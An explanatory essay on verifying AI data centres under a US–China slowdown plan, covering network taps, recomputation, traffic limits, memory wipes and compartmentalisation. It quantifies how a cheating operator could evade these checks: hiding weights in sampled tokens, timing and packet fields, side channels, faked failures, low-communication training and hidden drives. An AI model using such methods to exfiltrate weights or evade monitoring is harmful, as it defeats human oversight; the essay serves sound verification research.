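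The cheapest arrangement is probably to concentrate the requests on as few servers as possible, switch the others off, and fill the remaining memory with random data. A meter can easily confirm that a server is off, whereas *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on how much hidden computation a running chip can do. The drawback is a slower response to sudden demand, since a server that was off needs time to start up and load its model.

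## How much can leak out or accumulate between two wipes?

A rack with a network limit of 10 MB per second can take in at most 216 GB of undeclared data in six hours, about a fifth of what it would need to restore a covertly trained model with a trillion one-byte weights. How much can leak out depends mainly on how exactly the verifier can recompute the outputs. A fleet of 200,000 chips could leak from about 5 GB to more than 100 GB in the same six hours.

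Whether verified machines need wiping at all depends on how much can leak out or accumulate between wipes. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a year-by-year account in which America makes only good choices and everyone else behaves naturally. The plan combines network taps, recomputation, traffic limits and memory wipes.

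In August a reviewer of the plan objected that a rack's memory shouldn't matter if the verifier checks every bit the rack sends. A secretly trained model is little use to a prover who can't get it out of the building, and any answers it gave to customers would fail recomputation. A contributor to the plan replied that wiping is a second line of defence, because neither recomputation nor side-channel protection will be perfect. This reply is convincing only if the gaps in those two protections are big enough to matter.

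### What the gateway removes

A tap's hashes commit the prover to the traffic that crossed the link, but some packet fields, such as port numbers, sequence numbers and padding, look random even when the prover is honest. A dishonest prover could replace them with pieces of a hidden message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes a gateway that overwrites these fields before the traffic leaves.

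The new values have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connections, but neither the prover nor the verifier can be allowed to choose them. The two sides therefore use a coin-flip protocol. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit, writing a 1 where they differ and a 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Neither side can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's.

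Timing can carry messages too, so the gateway holds packets for 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule. A 100-gigabit link can carry about 625,000 small packets in that time. A prover could send about 19 bits per interval by varying the number of packets. Varying their order could send far more, in theory about 11 million bits per interval if each packet belonged to a different connection. To prevent both leaks, the gateway would send a fixed number of packets for each connection, in a fixed order.

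The prover can also leak information by faking hardware failures. Judging by Meta's experience training Llama 3, about 96 failures a day would look normal on a fleet of 200,000 chips. If each one cuts off an answer somewhere in its first 8,000 tokens, the choice of where to stop carries 13 bits, for a total of only about 1,250 bits a day.

The design has so far run only in simulation, at about 39 megabits per second. Other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, but one party had to trust it.

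### What can hide in the answers

The answers are the largest remaining channel. The post *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* points out that the verifier can't put a bandwidth limit on output tokens, because the data centre exists to produce them.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. A prover could pretend to pick at random while choosing tokens that encode a message. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits. The fleet produces about 400 million tokens per second, so it could send out a 1 TB model in 19 minutes. The text would be gibberish at that rate. Plausible text would carry only a few bits per token, but it could still send out the model within hours.

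The defence is to make the prover commit to the random numbers in advance, so that the verifier can repeat the choice of each token as well as the calculation. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues analysed this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) and cut the worst-case leak to about 0.5% of the maximum, with a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. For the model with the 152,000-token vocabulary, that is roughly 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for the whole fleet. At that rate, leaking the 1 TB model would take 2.3 days.

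Those 0.1 bits come from rounding differences, which can make two nearly tied tokens swap places. The verifier has to accept either one, so the prover can choose between them to send a message.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a workshop paper from 2026, turns this idea into a general limit. A verifier device records commitments to the encrypted traffic, and the prover must later show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less room there is for anything else. In information theory, the unexplained part of a token is

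−log₂ *p* bits

where *p* is the probability that the recomputation gave to that token. A token predicted with 99% probability leaves 0.014 bits unexplained, one predicted with 50% leaves one bit, and a token chosen from 152,000 equally likely ones leaves 17. The verifier can add these up and doesn't have to decide whether each small difference is innocent. The paper describes a design and a plan for a prototype.

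DiFR, a method by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), checks whether the declared model produced a given text. The verifier feeds the finished answer back into the model as if it were a prompt, which is much faster than generating it again. According to Cankaya, DiFR can detect a change in number format, or any other change that affects the results at least as much. It can catch a substituted model with little computation, but because it tolerates rounding differences, an answer that passes can still carry some hidden bits.

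Exact recomputation would close this channel. DeepSeek reports that software that makes results reproducible reduces performance only minimally, and Thinking Machines Lab reports a loss of about 5%. But it is hard to keep every part of a large, changing software system reproducible at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* suggests instead that the server send the gateway its 50 or so most likely tokens, and that the gateway add a little noise before choosing one. The noise would mask the rounding differences and add only microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds.

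### What random checks leave over

Even if the verifier recomputes answers exactly, it checks only a sample of them. If it checks 3,000 of the fleet's 17 billion daily requests, each answer has about a 1 in 5.7 million chance of being checked. A cheater could replace 3.9 million answers with hidden data before the chance of detection reached 50%. At 2,000 tokens per answer and 17 bits per token, those answers would hold about 17 GB.

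This limits how much data the cheater can send in total, however slowly they send it, because every false answer adds to the risk of being caught. Sending 1 TB would take about 230 million false answers, and the verifier would expect to catch 41 of them.

Compression helps the cheater a lot. Researchers have compressed a model's weights 16-fold with little loss of ability, after brief further training, and expect a hundredfold may be possible. At a hundredfold, the cheater would need to send only 10 GB and would have a 66% chance of escaping detection. Ten times as many checks would cut that chance to less than 2%, so the verifier can fix this problem fairly easily. But more checks would not reduce the leak of 0.1 bits per token, because those differences pass every check.

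### Side channels that bypass the taps

Data that leaves by radio, sound or power line never reaches a tap. Cankaya surveyed these routes in MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on risks from advanced AI.)

| Route | Possible speed without defences | Proposed defence |
|---|---|---|
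| Radio waves from ordinary memory chips | 300 kilobits per second close up, 100 through a concrete wall | Metal enclosures and jamming |
| Sound through solid metal | 17 megabits per second through 6 cm of steel | Air gaps between racks, damping underneath |
| Power cables | 1 kilobit per second with software alone, several megabits with a hidden modem | Filters and jamming |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of kilobits per second (estimated) | A grounded tank in which the water falls through air |

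All these defences make the signal weaker relative to the noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a channel can carry information:

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

*B* is the range of frequencies available, and *S*/*N* is the signal power divided by the noise power. To limit a channel with a 1 GHz range to one kilobit per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal.

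Enclosures weaken the signal, and jammers add noise. The noise would normally blind the verifier's own sensors too, but the verifier generates it and so can subtract it from their readings, which the prover can't do. In one test with ordinary radios, this subtraction reduced the noise about 8,000-fold.

Power cables show why several defences are necessary. Filters have to let low frequencies through, because the power arrives at about 60 cycles per second. Even with commercial filters, the 64 cables of an eight-rack unit could together carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits per second. Cankaya expects jamming to reduce each cable's rate to tens of bits per second.

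The survey estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1–0.5% of their price, and would limit the leak to single-digit kilobits per second. These estimates are based on three weeks of research and no prototype, so the limit is a target that engineers still have to test. The cost estimate also excludes guards and destructive inspections, which could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time ten racks are taken apart.

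Even with a limit on each unit, leakage adds up across a fleet. At 5 kilobits per second, a single unit would need more than three years to leak a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights. A fleet of 200,000 chips fills about 350 such units. If each unit held a copy of the model and leaked a different part, the whole model could leak in four days. The prover would need a working transmitter or receiver at every unit, which gives inspectors about 350 chances to find one.

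| Route out of a 200,000-chip fleet | Rate | Time to send 1 TB | Amount in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without recomputation | 6.9 gigabits per second | 19 minutes | 19 TB |
| Answers with 0.1 bits per token unexplained | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days | 108 GB |
| Side channels at 5 kilobits per second per unit | 1.7 megabits per second | 53 days | 4.7 GB |
| Faked hardware failures | 1,250 bits per day | 18 million years | 39 bytes |

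The first three rows are worst cases, in which the prover uses the entire fleet to leak one file, but they still support the reply to the August objection. If recomputation tolerates rounding differences, a large model could leak out within days, and a wipe every six hours would erase it before most of it had leaked. Wipes protect small results much less, since a file of a few gigabytes could leak out before the first wipe.

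### Training with little communication

Wipes also limit what a prover can build up inside the racks. Training a leading model takes many racks, which normally exchange weight updates constantly over a fast back-end network. Prompts and answers travel over a separate front-end network. Plan A would remove the back-end cables, and inference could mostly continue if operators kept each request within one rack.

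Removing the cables achieves little by itself. Rough estimates put the front-end network at 1 TB per second per rack, compared with 4 TB for the back end. An update to a trillion weights, at one byte each, would still get through in about a second. The verifier therefore also has to limit the front-end traffic. A rack that serves text needs only a few megabytes per second if the traffic is compressed, so the limit might be 10 MB per second. The same update would then take

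10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds

or about 28 hours. Operators would have to change how they send answers, though. Streaming services commonly wrap each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a 72-chip rack would send 29 MB per second, nearly three times the limit.

A cheater could respond with training methods in which racks rarely communicate, such as DiLoCo and SparseLoCo. Each rack trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sharing a compressed version of its changes. In a controlled test with a small model of two billion weights, 16 copies that exchanged 16-fold compressed updates every 50 steps did as well as ordinary training. In a larger trial of SparseLoCo, 20 copies of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold relative to 32-bit numbers.

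The reviewer who raised the August objection applied those figures to a model with a trillion weights. At four bytes per weight, an update is 4 TB. Compressing it 146-fold reduces it to about 27 GB, which takes 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If each training step takes ten seconds, 30 steps take five minutes. Training and sending the update would therefore take the racks about 51 minutes, roughly ten times as long as the training alone.

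This estimate could be wrong in either direction. A leading model would need thousands of copies instead of 20, and nobody compared Covenant-72B with the same model trained in the ordinary way. Each rack must also receive the combined changes from all the others, which may not compress as well. But researchers have had little reason to make training work at such low speeds, and with more reason to try, they would probably improve it.

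A tenfold slowdown is far from enough for Plan A. The plan's most optimistic estimate is that 0.1% of the world's AI computing power would escape monitoring. A cheater could always train on the unmonitored chips, so the reviewer used a thousandfold slowdown on the monitored chips as the goal. Beyond that point, the unmonitored chips would matter more than the monitored ones.

If the taps cover every rack and not just the edge of the data centre, recomputation can limit how much each rack smuggles out. At 0.1 unexplained bits per token, a rack can leak about 14 kilobits per second, so sending the 27 GB update would take about six months. With both defences working, covert training across many racks is practically impossible, and the case for wiping gets weaker. But a verifier might have to do without recomputation because, unlike bandwidth limits and wipes, it requires the prover to let a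 rival's machines handle secrets.

### What a wipe takes away

SparseLoCo keeps the messages small, but the changes stored on each rack still accumulate. After weeks of training, nearly every weight in a rack's copy differs from its starting value. If the verifier wipes the rack and lets only approved weights back in at full speed, the rack returns to its starting weights. To resume training where it left off, it has to load all the accumulated changes over the slow link.

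If the changes take up *S* bytes, the limit is *b* bytes per second and the rack runs for a time *T* between wipes, the share of that time left for training is at most

1 − *S* / (*bT*)

When *S* is larger than *bT*, the rack can't finish restoring its data before the next wipe. The table shows how long it takes to restore a model with a trillion weights.

| What the rack has to restore | Size | Time at 10 MB per second |
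|---|---|---|
| Full training state, at 16 bytes per weight | 16 TB | 19 days |
| All the changes, at one byte per weight | 1 TB | 28 hours |
| The same, compressed 16-fold | 63 GB | 1.7 hours |
| The same, compressed a hundredfold | 10 GB | 17 minutes |

A six-hour schedule blocks training in the first two cases. In the third case, the rack would spend only about a third of its time catching up. It's unclear whether training would still work, because each cycle would discard some detail, along with the running averages that training software uses to choose its next step. No known experiment has tested this, and the strength of the whole defence depends on the answer.

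A cheater could also avoid the problem by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. The added weights might fit into a few gigabytes and be restored within minutes of a wipe. Wipes are therefore much better at stopping a cheater from training a new leading model than from adjusting an approved one.

A lower limit on incoming data would help. At 2 MB per second, even the 63 GB version would take nearly nine hours to send in, but the limit would leave the rack little bandwidth for images and long documents. Wiping at unpredictable times also helps, because a cheater that doesn't know when the next wipe is due has to keep sending out its progress.

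The method also depends on what counts as approved. A prover could secretly train a model elsewhere and submit it as an innocent one. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a declared training history for any model in large-scale use. The verifier would rerun parts of that history and look for signs of forgery, such as joined pieces of different training runs. The starting weights and the order of the training data would have to be verifiably random. Baker and colleagues don't know which of these requirements would be enough.

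A hidden disk would be a simpler way to defeat the scheme, since one undeclared 20 TB drive could hold the full training state through every wipe. MIRI lists undeclared drives as a way to evade scheduled wipes and relies on inspectors to find them by opening randomly chosen servers.

### What a schedule costs

The table uses Amodo Design's estimates of 43 minutes for racks without disks and 24 hours for racks with them. In the table, each interval runs from the start of one wipe to the start of the next.

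| Length of wipe | Interval | Operating time lost | Most a rack can take in between wipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 minutes | 6 hours | 12% | 190 GB |
| 43 minutes | 1 day | 3% | 840 GB |
| 43 minutes | 3 days | 1% | 2.6 TB |
| 24 hours | 1 week | 14% | 5.2 TB |

A wipe that takes 24 hours can't happen daily, because the rack would never run. Weekly wipes would cause more downtime than the six-hour schedule and still give the rack enough time to restore 1 TB of changes five times.

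Wiping every six hours loses 12% of the time, which for a fleet of 200,000 chips at $30,000 each is like leaving $720 million of hardware idle. That loss also exceeds Cankaya's 10% ceiling for the cost of verification. Losing only 1% would require each wipe to take less than four minutes. A power cut followed by a fill over a fast network might be that fast, but nobody has tried it on an AI rack.

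Daily wipes seem like the better choice for now. Their overhead is 3%, and the 840 GB that can come in between them is still not enough to restore the full set of changes at one byte per weight. They are less effective against a cheater who compresses the changes, who would lose only 7% of the day to catching up, compared with a third of each cycle under more frequent wipes. If compressed training turns out to work, though, the verifier would do better to lower the limit on incoming data than to wipe four times as often.

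The wipes also may not be ready. *Fides*, an open-source testbed for the kind of tap that Plan A needs, mentions a status report in which Amodo Design graded memory wipes "uncertain".

### Video and other heavy traffic

These calculations assume that the racks handle text. A video stream might take 5 megabits per second, so a limit of 10 MB per second would allow a rack of 72 chips only 16 streams. Raising the limit to 100 MB per second would allow 160, but the racks could then send the 27 GB training update in less than five minutes. They could do this while calculating the next 30 steps, so the tenfold slowdown would almost disappear. To keep incoming data below 216 GB, the verifier would have to wipe every 36 minutes, which is less time than one wipe takes.

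Model-generated video is the easier case. If the verifier can recompute a video exactly from the prompt and the committed random numbers, it contains no unexplained data, whatever its size, so the limit could apply only to unexplained traffic. The recomputation would have to be very exact, because a tolerance that is harmless in text could allow a lot of data to be hidden in millions of pixels.

Incoming video is harder, because the verifier can't predict what a camera will show. Agents that watch a computer screen and models that control robots may need a lot of it. The contributor to Plan A describes how a cheater could use this. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones. Making the attempts takes most of the computation, so a small hidden data centre could adjust the weights and send them, disguised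 as video, to the monitored racks, which would use the new model to make the attempts.

Recomputation should expose this, because the attempts would come from a model that isn't approved. A wipe would force the cheater to send the weights again. The gateway could also re-encode incoming video to destroy hidden data while keeping the picture. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* considers this possible in principle but warns that it could reduce service quality. It may be simplest to keep video on separate racks with stricter checks, so the low limit can stay in place everywhere else.

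### Do compartments make wipes unnecessary?

Some designs try to rule out training by restricting traffic without inspecting its content. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing the chips into small groups and capping each group's traffic at a level high enough for inference but too low for training a leading model. A router sends each request to a random group, which makes it harder to split a model across groups that pass results along in a fixed order. This design needs no recomputation, but without recomputation a cheater can use the full traffic limit for training data, so the tenfold estimate still applies.

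*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, by Reuter and colleagues (2026), goes further. A data centre's work is compartmentalised if the prover can divide all the traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs that meet three conditions:

- each input is smaller than a set size;
- each output is smaller than a set size;
- the prover can compute the output from the input, together with a fixed set of weights and software, within a set amount of computation.

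The prover commits to the weights and software beforehand and can rerun the sampled pairs on its own computers, so no secrets reach the verifier's machines.

Inference easily meets these conditions. Training on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input as even a million-token prompt, and far more computation than one answer. Splitting the training into steps the size of a normal request would not help a cheater, because each step needs the training state from the previous one. For a model with a trillion weights, that state is at least 10 TB, millions of times the allowed input. Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass the test while training a leading model, even with algorithms designed to beat it.

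Compression alone wouldn't close the gap, since even a hundredfold reduction would leave at least 100 GB. The fixed weights are a more promising target. Operators occasionally need to update their models, and a prover could use each update to bring in the results of covert training. The verifier would have to limit how often the weights change and check where new ones came from, which is the same problem as deciding which weights to let back in after a wipe.

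Compartments also restrict only the work that shows up in traffic. If a group of racks trains by itself and sends nothing, there is no pair to test. This matters more for larger groups. At the training speed assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip), one 72-chip rack could do about 9 × 10²³ operations in a year, and an eight-rack unit about 7 × 10²⁴. The eight-rack total is less than a tenth of the revoked US order's threshold of 10²⁶, but it is enough to train a capable smaller model or substantially change an existing one.

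An agreement that only aims to stop new leading models could do without wipes if the compartments stay small and compartmentalization works as its designers argue. An agreement that also covers smaller models or changes to existing ones would still need wipes. With daily wipes, the eight-rack unit would lose its work after about 2 × 10²² operations, unless it had a hidden disk or could send its progress out before the wipe.
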